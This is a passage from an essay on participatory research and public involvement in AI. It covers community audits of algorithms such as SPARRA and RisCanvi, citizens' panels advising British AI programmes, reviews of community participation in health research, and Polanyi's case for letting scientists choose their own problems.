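The accurate model would fail the parity test, while the one that does what participants feared would pass. A better test would compare each group's average score with the share of that group who later went into hospital. The second model would fail this test because it predicted 8% for a group in which the true figure was 12%. To find out whether anyone was diagnosed late, an auditor would also need to know when patients first fell ill and what their doctors did with the scores.

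The participants may still have chosen the right harm. Di Campli San Vito, Stumpf and colleagues acknowledge that people found it hard and slow to devise measures directly related to the harms. Participants asked for examples and definitions, and the University of Glasgow reports that step-by-step prompts helped. It might work better still if participants chose the harm and the groups to compare, and a statistician then offered two or three measures and explained what each would miss. Participants would need to check the statistician's measures, because patients' questions about bedsores lost a good deal when specialists reworded them for trials.

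### When a system is convincing

Participants may also fail to notice a problem. Rezk and colleagues tested this on search engines in late 2025, with 21 people across three workshops. They recruited through posters and mailing lists at their university, and many participants were students or researchers, so the group was hardly an affected community in the usual sense.

Participants searched Wikipedia with two ranking programs. BM25 mainly matches words, and MonoT5 is a neural network that takes more account of meaning. For the search "famous doctor", BM25 put few relevant pages near the top, while MonoT5 did very well. Participants also saw a ranking that the researchers had manipulated.

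Participants described many possible effects of a bad ranking, including on what people believe and how groups are represented. But they trusted the better program and examined its results less critically, so some manipulation went undetected. Experts might have missed it too, but the result is still worrying for audits of current chatbots, which are much more convincing than MonoT5. Participants wanted to see the documents being searched and the logic of the ranking, because without those even a suspicious user has little to check.

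### What participants decided

The SPARRA participants decided which harm mattered most and whom to compare. They also helped design the tool, sketching its screens in the third workshop. In *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), teachers in Hawaiʻi also designed tools, in their case to catch AI's misrepresentations of culture.

PHAWM's participants seem to have changed the method in one important way. The researchers started with risks and harms, but participants wanted benefits included, and the released tool covers both. Participants also felt constrained by having only "pass" and "fail", and suggested a third option for effects that fit neither. The University of Glasgow's description of the February 2026 tool still mentions only pass and fail.

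Others had already decided that there would be an audit, that it would use a software tool, and that SPARRA and SAM, both named in Responsible AI UK's project summary, would be the examples. On its *Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies* page, the Digital Humanities Institute invites partner organisations to contribute "use cases and datasets", so an organisation with a system to examine could bring it to the project. A participant more worried about an algorithm that had stopped her benefits had no such route. In a related strand on museums and libraries, PHAWM's information sheet lists five questions for professionals to discuss and explains that their answers will help shape the auditing tools. This fits the first expectation, about who keeps control of the question.

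The University of Glasgow reports no change to SPARRA or SAM, and no withdrawal of either, as a result of the workshops. This is weak evidence against participatory auditing, because the workshops were mainly meant to design the tool and nobody could run the measure that participants wanted. The NHS bodies that developed SPARRA are partners in the project, so they are well placed to hear the findings.

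The tool lets the instigator of an audit, who is often likely to be the system's owner, decide whether to act on the results. O'Hara and colleagues say they designed their method to avoid participation-washing by giving users more control over the audit. Users lose that control once the instigator receives the results. The project cites the European Union's AI Act as a reason for better audits, but the Act does not apply to a system that the NHS builds and uses only in Scotland.

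The project is also working towards a certification scheme, which might put more pressure on system owners if hospitals and councils refused to buy uncertified systems. Patrizia Di Campli San Vito has called participatory auditing "a potential new selling point for AI". But a company could advertise that a diverse group had vetted its product without mentioning that half the group had failed it. A certificate would be more useful if, to get one, a company had to publish every participant's verdict and its own reply.

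### Audits that start with a complaint

Eticas, a foundation that audits algorithms, tries to involve people before anyone has chosen a system to audit. In its community-led audits, community members first identify a system that is hurting them, such as one that unfairly refuses them loans. Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum set out the full method in *Community-led AI Audits* and advise planning from the start for what follows the audit, such as a lawsuit or a campaign. The method has six planning steps, including a check on what data the auditors can legally obtain, and three steps for collecting data, analysing them and making recommendations.

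These audits can go ahead without the cooperation of the system's owner. Under European data protection law, people can ask a company for a copy of the data it holds about them and pass it to the auditors. Auditors can also set up fake accounts to see how a system treats different customers.

Galdon-Clavell and colleagues describe three cases. The first concerned Azul, a system the insurer Zurich used in Spain to estimate a person's age, smoking status and body mass index from their face and then suggest a price for life insurance. Cedown Jerez, an organisation for people with Down syndrome, found members willing to donate data for testing. Fundación Secretariado Gitano supplied a map of settlements that official records lacked for a study of whether ride-hailing apps offer worse prices or service in Roma neighbourhoods. That audit was still under way in January 2025.

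The third case was RisCanvi, which estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. The Eticas Foundation's *Latest News* page says RisCanvi has been in use since 2009 and influences parole. Iridia, a civil rights organisation, helped find interviewees and carried out interviews. Prison staff told the auditors that they did not know how RisCanvi worked and did not feel able to contradict it.

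The local organisations made these audits possible. However, Galdon-Clavell and colleagues do not report that any of the three audits began with a community's complaint, and their method also lets auditors pick a case and then approach the people affected. They also do not report any change to the three systems.

RisCanvi also shows why waiting for complaints would not be enough. The auditors found that the people it affected most directly were the least aware that it existed. Prisoners cannot object to a score they have never heard of, and many people in Scotland may not know they have a SPARRA score.

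## Members of the public advising a British AI research programme

People who have never heard of an AI system can form a view of it if they are given time to learn and experts to question. Connected by Data, a British advocacy group, tried this with 11 members of the public in November 2023, during the British government's AI Safety Summit. Three of them seem to have gone on to advise a research programme that awards grants, which put them closer to decisions about the research agenda than anyone auditing a finished system.

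### The People's Panel on AI

Connected by Data put the panel together in six weeks and had no funding for it at the start (Macaulay, *Weeknotes*, 2025). The Sortition Foundation picked the members at random to reflect the country's mix of ages, ethnic groups, regions, levels of deprivation and familiarity with AI (Tennison and Davies, *Let's give people power over AI*). The members included carers, civil servants, retired engineers and tearoom owners.

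Over four days they tried AI tools, went to sessions of the AI Fringe (public events in London alongside the summit) and watched the summit on a livestream. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023) describes a session in which the panel questioned a government official, a funder, an academic and a think-tank researcher about who should govern AI.

The organisers began with AI that members already used, such as phones, smart speakers and job application sites. Facilitators then helped the group work out what it wanted to ask. Davies recalls in *AI Funders Conference* that, a few days later, well-known speakers were on stage discussing how society would have to adapt to AI. A panel member in the back row asked, "Aren't we approaching this the wrong way around?" The member thought the discussion should start from what is good for society rather than from technology.

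Davies does not report the speakers' answer. He calls the question completely at odds with the dominant view, but some people around the panel already had similar views to the member's. Jack Stilgoe, the academic the panel questioned, had proposed that August that people ask of any AI technology whether it is good and whether we need it. The member may have come up with the idea independently or picked it up during the week.

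On the last day the panel made seven recommendations, which Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, sets out in full. In short, they were:

1. A global governing body for AI that includes citizens and works with the global south.
2. A British system of governance in which citizens share in decisions.
3. Public education about AI's risks and opportunities.
4. Training for people whose work AI changes, perhaps with money from employers.
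5. A continuing national conversation about AI, in which the panel would carry on.
6. A shared vision of life in which AI serves human needs.
7. Openness from everyone involved, for example through a "black box" record of an AI model that others could see when something went wrong.

None of these is a research question, but the panel's review of the summit and the Fringe comes closer, because members listed subjects they had wanted to hear more about. These included AI's effect on the climate, the power of technologists, and the harm social media already does. Members also wanted practical safety systems in case AI became a weapon of mass destruction. Their concerns covered AI safety in both the narrow and the broad sense, although they had just spent a week following a summit about the narrow one.

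The deputy head of techUK, an industry body, told the panel that its presentation was the most important AI event of his week. Davies asked the audience which recommendations they could commit to championing, but nobody there had to adopt any.

A later Connected by Data project seems to have had more effect. In October 2025 the organisation worked with England's Department for Education on classroom debates about generative AI. According to Davies, the results directly influenced national safety expectations for AI products in schools, including stronger prohibitions on tools that manipulate pupils' emotions or pretend to be human. The department had asked for these views and had a document to put them in. This fits the fifth expectation, that new questions count only where someone has to respond.

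### Six advisers to an £850,000 programme

Public Voices in AI was a year-long research programme that began in April 2024, funded by UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder. The University of Sheffield's *Public Voices in AI* gives the programme's budget as £850,000, about a quarter of what the participatory auditing project in Glasgow received. The programme studied how the public sees AI and how researchers could involve people, so it had little to do with AI safety in the narrow sense, and its budget was very small compared with those of the field's main funders.

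Connected by Data recruited six members of the public to advise it. Its *Public Voices in AI* explains that the organisation invited applications from people who had already taken part in public engagement on AI, then chose six from different places and backgrounds. The names Margaret, Sharif and Adam appear on the membership lists of both this group and the 2023 panel. The group met six times between July 2024 and February 2025, mostly online.

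Davies, who led the work for Connected by Data, says the group's input "shaped survey designs, grantmaking calls and decisions, and the presentation of findings". That would be a lot of influence for six people, but he gives no examples. The other accounts support some parts of the claim better than others.

| Part of the programme | What the group did | Evidence of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Public survey | Discussed which uses of AI to include | Davies's statement only |
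| Call for grant applications | Nothing on record before applications closed | Davies's statement, which the dates make doubtful |
| Grant decisions | Discussed which communities the proposed projects covered and missed | Davies's statement only |
| Presentation of findings | Worked with researchers on a cartoon strip about public attitudes to AI | Members describe helping with the design |

The university planned to open the call on 31 May 2024. Connected by Data recruited the group in June and held its first meeting in July. Action Together, a charity that publicised the call, gives the application deadline as 3 July. The group can hardly have influenced the terms of this call, though Davies may have meant a different one.

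It is harder to tell whether the group influenced the grant decisions. The programme planned to announce them by the end of July, and the group discussed the projects in August. One winner says it received its funding that month, so the decisions may have been made a few weeks late, leaving time for advice. The group might equally have been commenting on choices staff had already made.

Its role was advisory. Connected by Data describes it as "advisory input" to the people running each part of the programme, and no account mentions a vote or a veto. Arnstein would have called this placation. The programme's staff would have known the term, because their own guide to public involvement draws on her ladder, according to RAi UK's *Public Voices in AI*. In the Massachusetts housing study, by contrast, residents chose which research teams got the money.

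Anna Beckett (2025), who convened the group, writes in *Getting the best from a public advisory panel* that the programme adapted to feedback where it could, but members felt they would have added more if they had helped to design its work packages. This matches the second expectation, since the members joined late. Members also found the role odd at first, because staff wanted their advice on what researchers should ask other people more than their own opinions about AI.

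Beckett advises organisers to keep a "you said, we did" record. The group's last meeting reviewed how its input had shaped the programme's work, so the material for such a record probably exists, and publishing it would settle most of these doubts. A person would need to write it, because Beckett tried using AI to write up one session and found apparent hallucinations and wording that strayed from what members had said.

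The accounts of the advisory group come from its convener, project lead and members and from the programme's funder, and none cites an independent evaluation. The 2023 panel had an independent evaluator, whom Connected by Data quotes praising the team's energy and flexibility. The evaluator said this the day before the panel made its recommendations, so the praise is not evidence of what the recommendations achieved.

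### What community organisations studied

The programme also set aside up to £195,000, nearly a quarter of its budget, for projects with people who are harmed by AI or tend to be left out of AI research. Unlike the James Lind Alliance, which depends on others choosing to fund research into patients' questions, the programme could pay for the research itself.

The call that Action Together publicised offered £170,000 in grants of up to £50,000. Charities, community groups and social enterprises could apply, but universities could not lead a project. Applicants needed a bank account, the capacity to manage a grant and an existing relationship with the people concerned. All the work had to take place between 1 September and 31 December 2024, a very short period for a project whose participants are supposed to settle the research question first. In its annual report, RAi UK (2025) says that the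 fund supported four projects and names two of the organisations.

One was the Migrants' Rights Network, which asked how AI might affect people seeking asylum in London and the south of England. Its *AI Under Watch* describes workshops and interviews in which most participants accepted AI as a way to make the system faster or more consistent. They still wanted a person to make the final decision, partly because they doubted that a machine could interpret body language or dialect. A minority opposed any use of AI.

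Participants also talked a lot about problems that may be unrelated to AI, including wrong names and dates of birth, inaccurate interview transcripts, and the anguish of waiting for a decision. Some believed that AI had produced their transcripts, but the project could not establish this, and the Home Office, which runs the asylum system, was reluctant to release information. The Network and the participants then wrote a guide that explains, among other things, how to get a copy of an interview.

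The Network was looking into AI as part of its own campaign on the immigration system, so it had settled the subject before the workshops began. Participants moved from discussing the technology to discussing the institution using it, which fits the third expectation. A researcher who recorded only their opinions of AI would have missed the errors in the transcripts, which matter even more if software later uses those transcripts to help decide cases.

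The other organisation was the Workers' Observatory in Edinburgh, which brought together about twenty food delivery riders, most of them from an Indian background. Villares reports in *Observations on Gig Worker Organising* that they were increasingly worried about how the apps set their pay. An app offers a delivery at or just below its estimate of the lowest fee a rider will accept, and raises the fee if nobody accepts. Riders have less than a minute to decide, and they do not know whether accepting a low fee will lead the app to offer them even less in future.

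This would make a good, testable research question. Similar riders could follow different rules about which offers to accept, and researchers could then compare the fees each was offered. The riders instead wrote a survey of working conditions and distributed it themselves. Villares, a rider and the Observatory's secretary, reports that respondents earned well below the minimum wage on average and that 90% had physical pain from the work. He does not say how many people answered, and riders in pain might have been more willing to respond.

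The riders later formed their own organisation, which was still meeting when Villares wrote. In March 2025 the Observatory sent a deputation to Edinburgh's city council, which was considering a motion to restrict e-bikes. Villares says the council passed an amended version after hearing about the pressure riders work under, but does not say what it committed the council to do. The same month, both organisations presented their findings at an event in Parliament. Migrants' Rights Network's *AI Event in Parliament* notes that people from the asylum project took part, but reports no response from the government.

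Other funders have since put money into similar work. The University of Edinburgh's *Ten-year funding secured for research addressing conditions in the gig economy* reports a decade of support for the Observatory, which is unusual for a group of this kind. The National Lottery Community Fund's *£3m to help communities shape the future of AI* announces a pilot network of 50 community organisations.

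### A random sample or an affected community

The 11 panel members and the 20 riders all talked about AI and work, but the riders were much more specific. The panel was concerned about job losses and wanted training so nobody would be left behind. The riders wanted to know how an app decides what to pay them. Someone who has never delivered food would be unlikely to think of that question, and a random sample will usually contain few people who have. If one person in a hundred has had a particular experience, a random group of 11 has about a 90% chance of including nobody who has had it. Even the programme's survey of 3,513 people would include only about 35.

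A survey can make a serious harm look like a minor concern. Oman and Cannizzaro's *Re-viewing evidence as call to action* cites a 2022 survey of 15,000 Europeans, most of whom were not concerned about AI at all. The survey may describe Europeans in 2022 accurately, but it provides very little information about asylum seekers. Oman and Cannizzaro reviewed about 350 pieces of evidence on public attitudes for the programme and complain that some researchers add marginalised people to a sample without designing the study or the analysis with them in mind.

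Random selection is more useful for decisions that affect everyone, such as how much a country should spend on preventing an unlikely disaster. It also makes it harder for organisers to pick people who agree with them, but 11 randomly selected people are still not a reliable measure of public opinion. The AI Fringe report on the week acknowledges that no single group can speak for the whole public and that the panel's members disagreed on some things.

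Affected communities have the opposite weakness. Twenty riders can explain a pay system in detail but cannot show whether it deserves research money more than errors in asylum interviews do. Participants may also share the views of the organisation that recruited them. That does not seem to have happened in the asylum project, where most participants were more willing to accept AI than the Network's campaign against a "Digital Hostile Environment" might suggest.

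Tennison and Davies, whose organisation ran the random panel, argue that decisions about using a particular system need a dialogue with the people it affects. They give the example of software that directs police patrols. People might welcome it on streets with a run of burglaries, but object if it led to more stop-and-search in areas with large ethnic minority populations.

The six advisers to Public Voices in AI were neither a random sample nor a single affected community. Beckett thought their earlier experience of discussing AI gave them confidence, and they could consult friends, family and colleagues. In Connected by Data's *Beyond Tech Experts*, members describe discussing older people's fear of losing human contact and how South Asian communities might see AI tools. But the entry requirement favoured people who already had the time and inclination for such exercises. Many of the riders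 Villares describes work six or seven days a week, and few are likely to have met that requirement.

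## The power, money and expertise the cases required

Before any adviser joined Public Voices in AI, its organisers had set its subject, its budget and the rules on who could advise it. In each of the seven cases, people who were not themselves affected made some decisions of this kind, which varied by case.

| Case | Who framed the topic | Who chose the participants | Who held the budget | Who could stop or publish the work | Which question changed |
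|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts housing study | The Conservation Law Foundation and MIT | Local organisations that the study's leaders had picked | The partner organisations, with a foundation's money; residents later awarded $60,000 | Mostly academics, with residents as co-authors of some work | From one property fund's effect on health to gentrification and ownership of change |
| James Lind Alliance | Each partnership's funder and steering group | The steering group, though its survey was open | A charity or university for the list; other funders for the studies | The partnership published its list; funders could ignore it | More about therapy and care, less about drugs |
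| AIDS drug trials | Government researchers and drug companies | Activists, who chose themselves | Government and drug companies | Patients could refuse to enrol; activists later voted on committees | Who could join a trial and what counted as success |
| Data Workers' Inquiry | The organisers | The organisers | The organisers; each worker managed a small budget | Workers owned their pieces, but non-disclosure agreements still applied | Workers chose their own; no AI company is known to have changed its research |
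| Anthropic's and OpenAI's public input | The developers | The developers and their survey companies | The developers | The developers | No research question, but a few rules for models |
| Participatory auditing in Glasgow | University researchers | University researchers | University researchers, with public money | Researchers; after an audit, whoever started it | Audits came to cover benefits as well as harms |
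| People's Panel and Public Voices in AI | Connected by Data and programme staff | Connected by Data, using random selection for the panel | The organisers, with public money for the later programme | The organisers | None with good evidence; riders with a grant wrote their own survey |

Affected people did not frame the topic alone in any of the seven cases. Yet they changed a lot in Massachusetts and in the AIDS trials, and very little in the developers' surveys, so who framed the topic can't fully explain the difference. The cases also differed in pay, time, training, prior organisation, control of data, and whether anyone had to respond. Seven cases are too few to separate the effects of all these factors, especially as people tend to write up the projects they are proud of.

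### How often communities define the problem

Reviews of health research cover many more projects, in much less detail. *Community Participation in Health Systems Research* (George, Mehra and colleagues, 2015) examined 260 articles about low- and middle-income countries. Communities helped to carry out the intervention in 95% of them but helped to define the problem in only 18%. Part of this gap arises because the review looked for projects in which communities did substantial work on delivery or monitoring, and excluded those that only consulted people at the design stage. Still, only five of the articles mentioned power or control.

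Projects that call themselves participatory do somewhat better. *A Systematic Literature Review of Community-Based Participatory Health Research* (Ricks, Arthur and colleagues, 2022) found 48 American studies that claimed a participatory or community-engaged approach with sexual and gender minorities. Community members helped choose the research question in 21 studies, helped write the proposal in three, and shared financial responsibility in none. Seven studies reported none of the 13 kinds of involvement on the review's checklist. Ricks and colleagues were fairly strict, giving no credit when only a clinic or charity had spoken for the people it served.

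James and Schmitt (2026), in *Reintroducing community health psychology*, searched ten health psychology journals and found 30 studies that used participatory methods among 14,084 articles. On average, these studies reported 2.67 of nine participatory elements, and a third reported just one. Most participatory health research appears in other journals, so the small number of studies is not very surprising. The low average is more informative, because the researchers themselves described their work as participatory.

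A review of tuberculosis research found the opposite pattern. Chavez-Rimache, Ugarte-Gil and Brunette (2023), in *The community as an active part in the implementation of interventions*, sorted 175 studies with a version of the scheme that George and colleagues had used. Of these studies, 63% involved communities in identifying needs or problems, and 52% involved them in carrying out interventions.

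| Share of studies involving communities in | George and colleagues | Ricks and colleagues | James and Schmitt | Chavez-Rimache and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defining the problem or question | 18% | 44% | 30% | 63% |
| Designing the study or intervention | 50% | 52% | 43% | 37% |
| Delivery or data collection | 95% | 40% | 43% | 52% |
| Money | 31% | 0% | 3% | 25% |

The tuberculosis figure is a real counterexample to the idea that communities nearly always arrive late, but probably a smaller one than it looks. Chavez-Rimache and colleagues widened the category to "needs, risk factors and/or definition of problems". Former patients who helped with a survey of why their neighbours stopped taking their pills might count, even if a health ministry had chosen the subject. Only nine of the 175 studies used community-based participatory research, and only four of those followed all its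 principles. (Some of the paper's percentages use a total of 130 studies, not 175.)

All four reviews depend on what researchers wrote down. Journals have word limits, and an early conversation with a tenants' group is easy to cut. The true figures for involvement may therefore be higher, though researchers also have some reason to mention a partnership that makes their work look better.

### Control of money

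In the articles that George and colleagues reviewed, communities managed resources in 80 and helped define the problem in 46. So in at least 34 articles, a community managed resources with no recorded part in defining the problem. For example, a village committee might run a medicine fund under rules that somebody in the capital wrote. These counts cannot show what caused what.

By contrast, in 21 of the studies with sexual and gender minorities, community members helped choose the question, although none of those studies reported sharing financial responsibility. Control of money is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for having some say over the question.

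However, a grant usually limits which questions are still open. *Balancing principles, power, and pragmatism* (Cowley, Martin and colleagues, 2026) is unusually frank about this. The team received €18,000 from Sport Ireland to find out what research people wanted on women's sport and physical activity across the island of Ireland. Ten academics and two local sports partnerships wrote the application. The 17 public contributors joined afterwards, so they had no say in the overarching questions, the budget, the time commitment or how meetings would run.

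The researchers aimed for "partnership" on Arnstein's ladder in running the project, and "citizen control" in setting the priorities. Then university hiring and finance procedures delayed them by three months. They dropped a planned round of interviews before the contributors had joined, and drafted the survey themselves to save time. The contributors commented on the draft, and the researchers rewrote it twice. One contributor said it felt like "giving feedback on something that already existed". Cowley and colleagues admit that the work sometimes came closer to consultation.

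Some contributors felt that they had a voice, although no more than seven of the 17 filled in the feedback form after either workshop. The academics fully intended to share power, but they had promised a funder a result before any contributors had joined.

Residents in Massachusetts were better placed when they awarded their own research grants, because they could ask a question first and then look for somebody to answer it. A funder copying this would need to release some money before settling the topic, which is hard if its rules require a detailed plan with every application. For this reason, Ricks and colleagues recommend more flexible budgets and a freer choice of topic.

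### Pay, time and training

ACT UP's volunteers showed that people can redefine a research problem without being paid. But many of them had HIV, which gave them a very strong reason to work for nothing, and they were far from typical of people with AIDS. Pay probably affects who can afford to take part more than whether anyone does.

Pay can be a tiny part of a project's budget. What the Glasgow auditing project paid to people who attended its workshops on hospital admissions came to about 0.04% of its grant. (The grant covers much else, so this is a poor measure of how much the researchers cared about participants.)

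On a fixed budget, paying people can also limit how much time they contribute. The Irish researchers wanted to pay 17 people at recommended rates, which limited how much they could ask of them. They held two online workshops of two hours each, five months apart. A smaller group might have had more influence for the same money, but it would have represented fewer of the people the project was about.

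Choosing a question does not always take long. Patients in Glasgow rated their list of harms within two workshops, and data workers finished a whole inquiry in a few months, although they had been thinking about their jobs for years. It takes much longer for several groups to agree on a question and turn it into something a study can measure, as residents in Massachusetts found with ownership of change.

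A short project may record what worries people but still leave specialists to decide what to study. The Glasgow patients, for example, could name a harm but did not find a measure that would detect it.

Training also helps people defend a question once specialists start to reword it. AIDS activists could argue with statisticians, while patients and carers in the diabetes partnership had to accept a narrower question than the one they had asked. People can notice some problems without training in epidemiology, such as a clinic that closes before they finish work. Chavez-Rimache and colleagues report that 111 of the tuberculosis studies involved communities in identifying needs or problems and 57 trained community workers, so at least 54 of the 111 recorded no such training.

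Communities can also get help from a specialist who answers to them. Philadelphia's residents' council hired its own planners, and the residents in Massachusetts interviewed academics before choosing any. This takes money, but no one in the community has to train as a statistician, and it may be more realistic for a subject as technical as AI.

### Patients who invited a university

The Italian project ProSafe went further than most in this direction. The Patient Safety Council is a board of leaders from four national patients' associations, which represent people with cancer, haemophilia and related disorders, and inflammatory bowel disease. The council wanted to know how people would manage their medicines safely as care moved from hospitals into homes and online. *Patients' Associations as Co‐Creators of Knowledge* (Moretti, Colpo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the council set the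 main aims and then invited the University of Verona to work on them.

The partners rated how much power the council had over each decision.

| Decision | Who decided |
|---|---|
| Aims and study design | The patients' council |
| Whom to survey | Both |
| How to recruit them | Academics, after discussion |
| What the survey asked | The patients' council |
| How to collect the data | Both |
| How to analyse the data | Academics, who explained it to the council |
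| What the results meant and how to present them | The patients' council |

The academics still wrote the first draft of the survey, from published research and national regulations. Council members then met to discuss it and had two weeks to revise it individually, and each association tested it on six people. The council had the final say on content and the academics on method. This division of labour seems sensible because patients kept control of what the study was for and what its results meant without having to learn how to run the statistics.

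ProSafe therefore suggests that affected people can keep control of a research question if they are organised before they meet the researchers. But the drug company Roche had helped to organise them. Roche supported the council's creation in 2020, introduced the council to the university and helped with the contracts. Moretti and colleagues call Roche a "neutral external facilitator" with no direct part in designing the research. Yet their own table records an "initial brainstorming" between the company and the council on the aims and the study design, and Roche is among the authors' affiliations.

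Roche may well have behaved properly. The survey was about how care is organised, which the patients' associations had good reason to care about. But a drug company has an interest in how people take medicines at home, and a council that depended on the company's support might not have proposed a study of prices. The James Lind Alliance avoids this problem by excluding drug companies from its partnerships. An association of data workers started with an AI developer's support would raise the same doubt, even if the developer behaved fairly.

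Moretti and colleagues consider it uncommon for communities to help define a project's goals, yet an overview of reviews that they cite found that 423 of 787 studies (54%) had engaged stakeholders in identifying the research questions. However, "stakeholders" can include officials and clinicians, and being consulted about a question gives people less control than setting it themselves and then finding a university to work with.

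### Refugees in Kakuma

The patients' associations had national offices and experienced leaders. Refugees in Kakuma, a large camp in north-western Kenya, were in a much weaker position when aid organisations asked for their help with AI. In December 2024 CDAC Network, which works on communication with people in crises, and FilmAid Kenya ran a pilot in the camp and the nearby Kalobeyei settlement. They wanted to involve refugees in designing and governing AI for humanitarian work. They describe the pilot as the first documented attempt of its kind.

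CDAC Network's *Addressing power dynamics in participatory AI for crisis-affected communities* concludes that the pilot exposed "power imbalances that undermine genuine community involvement". Organisations seldom write this about their own projects, which makes the conclusion easier to believe. The pilot had outside organisers, and the British government funded the resulting policy brief.

CDAC Network notes elsewhere that AI already affects who receives aid. People who depend on that aid can hardly threaten to leave the system the way AIDS patients could threaten to leave a trial. *Power, governance, and accountability in humanitarian artificial intelligence*, published by the Harvard Humanitarian Initiative, argues more generally that workshops and local data collection are insufficient when outsiders still choose the model, decide how much risk is acceptable and control what the agency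 buys.

Other humanitarian projects have not always consulted refugees. *The Right to AI* (2025) lists nine examples of participatory AI, including Project Dorian, which adapted AI for crisis logistics. The paper names charity staff and data scientists as the participants, not the people waiting for supplies.

Kakuma does have refugee-run organisations, but they are hard to keep going. In allAfrica's *The Humanitarian System Celebrates Refugee-Led Organisations, Then Starves Them*, an opinion piece from April 2026, the founder of Solidarity Initiative for Refugees describes saying goodbye to a talented colleague every few months. One had spent two years building trust and writing lessons in digital skills, and another had learned to handle funders' compliance rules. A project that trains a few people and leaves may therefore not add much to what a community can do, because those people take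 their skills with them when they get better jobs.

The pilot may still have had some effect. In *Community-in-the-loop*, McElhinney credits refugees in Kakuma with guidance that shaped the SAFE AI framework, a set of standards for AI in humanitarian work. McElhinney is executive director of CDAC Network, which looks after the framework. Other aid agencies are free to use or ignore it.

Across these examples, prior organisation looks more important than pay or training. Participants were already organised in Massachusetts, the AIDS trials and ProSafe, as were the data workers. The people who answered the AI developers' surveys shared no organisation, so nobody could object on their behalf when a company took one suggestion and left another. But project leaders also recruit through organisations because it is easier, which makes it hard to find a project where unorganised people had a fair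 chance and failed. Individuals who answer a James Lind Alliance survey can supply a good question, but if no charity keeps reminding funders about it, as with cellulitis, it tends to stay on the list unfunded.

### Control of data and publication

A community can ask a question without controlling any data, but may not get an answer. The Glasgow patients wanted to compare people by income or employment, which the hospital software did not record. Data workers could describe how badly they thought their instructions worked, but could not legally publish the instructions. Residents in Massachusetts had fewer of these problems because they collected their own data from neighbours.

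James and Schmitt found community oversight, such as ethical approval by an advisory board or a tribal committee, in ten of their 30 studies. Such oversight can protect people from a harmful study, but it could also block a good one, such as the trial of AZT in pregnant women that some activists opposed.

The danger is greater when a powerful partner has the veto. For example, a council that helps plan a study of its own benefits software might delay a report that shows the software failing. It seems safer to guarantee that affected people can publish their own account and disagree in print with the academics than to let any partner suppress the results. The Data Workers' Inquiry came close to offering this guarantee.

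### Somebody who has to respond

The cases fit the fifth expectation reasonably well, but not perfectly. The AIDS researchers needed patients, and the Massachusetts property fund was listening to its own sister organisation. Data workers had nobody in a similar position, and AI companies largely carried on as before. Two cases fit less well. A trial of breathing exercises for asthma was funded after patients and clinicians put the question on a list, and Anthropic added a principle about disability, though neither step was required.

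A duty to respond may therefore be too strict a condition. In these examples, someone with money or authority already wanted an answer before the public gave one, as did England's Department for Education when it asked about AI in schools. Relying on this is risky because an organisation seldom wants answers that would require it to give up a great deal. AIDS activists, for example, had to protest to get their committee seats.

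ProSafe has not yet faced this test. By March 2026 the partners had collected their survey data but were still discussing what to do about the findings. The council had more control over its questions than almost any other group described here, but the Italian health system does not have to act on the findings.

### Whether the costs are worth it

Most writers on participation want more of it, and few assess its drawbacks. Oliver, Kothari and Mays (2019) do so in *The dark side of coproduction*, where they identify five types: drawbacks for the research itself, the way it runs, people's careers, people's personal lives, and the reputation of scholarship in general. A project may take longer and answer a dull or purely local question. Researchers may lose time they needed for publications, or lose credibility because colleagues regard them as campaigners. Participants may give up their time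 and then find that the researchers used only the comments that suited them.

Several of these drawbacks occurred in the cases. Miceli's team had trouble getting academic credit for the data workers' inquiries. In Ireland, two of the ten academics had two paid hours a week to run the project, and one felt "totally overwhelmed". Oliver and colleagues suspect that this kind of work falls mostly on junior researchers, women and people of colour. However, they base much of their list on their own experience and don't measure how often each drawback occurs, so their evidence for the drawbacks is about as weak as the evidence they criticise for the benefits.

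They recommend a cautious approach: researchers should first decide what they want from co-production, then check whether another method would achieve it. They suggest relying on co-production less when findings are likely to be controversial, when partners have serious conflicts of interest, or when time and money are short. It suits projects that need a partner's active cooperation, and projects about how best to introduce a policy rather than whether to introduce it.

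This is good advice for what Oliver and colleagues mainly had in mind, evaluating a policy together with the officials responsible for it. Officials who have staked their careers on a programme should not help decide whether it works. An AI developer that co-produced a study of its own model's safety would be in much the same position.

The advice is less convincing for affected people with little power. AIDS trials were controversial and full of conflicting interests, and outsiders contributed most on the points where researchers disagreed. Disagreement between tenants and landlords over rents would be a poor reason to exclude tenants from a housing study. Following the advice too strictly would limit communities to uncontroversial subjects. The warning about time and money is harder to dismiss, since the Irish project fell short of its intentions on a budget of €18,000.

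Oliver and colleagues also think researchers can achieve most of the usual aims of co-production by other means. Researchers who want to understand patients, for instance, might learn as much from a systematic review of published accounts of their experiences. A review would often be cheaper and could include many more people than a workshop. But it only works when someone has already asked the right question and published the answer. A review of research on food delivery might well have missed what the riders in Edinburgh wanted to know about their pay.

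## Whether the model works for research on catastrophic AI risk

The delivery riders in Edinburgh could ask a good question about their pay because they dealt with the app every day. Safety research in the narrow sense mostly tries to prevent catastrophes caused by AI, and nobody has lived through one. The case for letting specialists set the questions is therefore stronger here than it was for housing or drug trials.

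### Letting scientists choose their own problems

The classic defence of specialists' control of research is *The Republic of Science* (1962), by Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. Polanyi imagines a group of people trying to finish an enormous jigsaw as fast as possible. If each takes a share of the pieces away to work on alone, hardly any will fit together. If one person directs everybody, the group can do no better than that person could alone. They finish fastest when they work in sight of one another, so that whenever someone fits a piece, the others can see which pieces can go in next. Polanyi thought science worked the same way, since researchers read each other's results and whoever is closest to a problem is usually the best judge of the next step.

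He also argued that nobody can steer research towards useful results, because nobody can foresee them. In January 1945 a BBC programme asked him and Bertrand Russell what technical uses Einstein's theory of relativity might have. Neither could think of any, and the first atomic bomb exploded six months later.

Later that year the Royal Society had its committees list neglected subjects that deserved more support. Polanyi sat on the chemistry committee and thought its list vague and trivial. As far as he could tell, the exercise had almost no effect on British universities. But eminent scientists wrote those lists, so the episode is evidence against priority lists in general, not against lists by the public in particular.

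Polanyi's argument only partly fits AI safety. He excluded research in industrial and government laboratories, and he accepted that scientists might willingly work on tasks of public interest in an emergency. AI safety research exists to prevent harm, companies do a lot of it, and its funders already publish lists of the problems they want solved. By Polanyi's standards, those lists interfere with science as much as a citizens' panel would. His argument supports a narrower claim much better, that a researcher who notices something odd inside a model should be able to investigate it immediately, without waiting for a committee.

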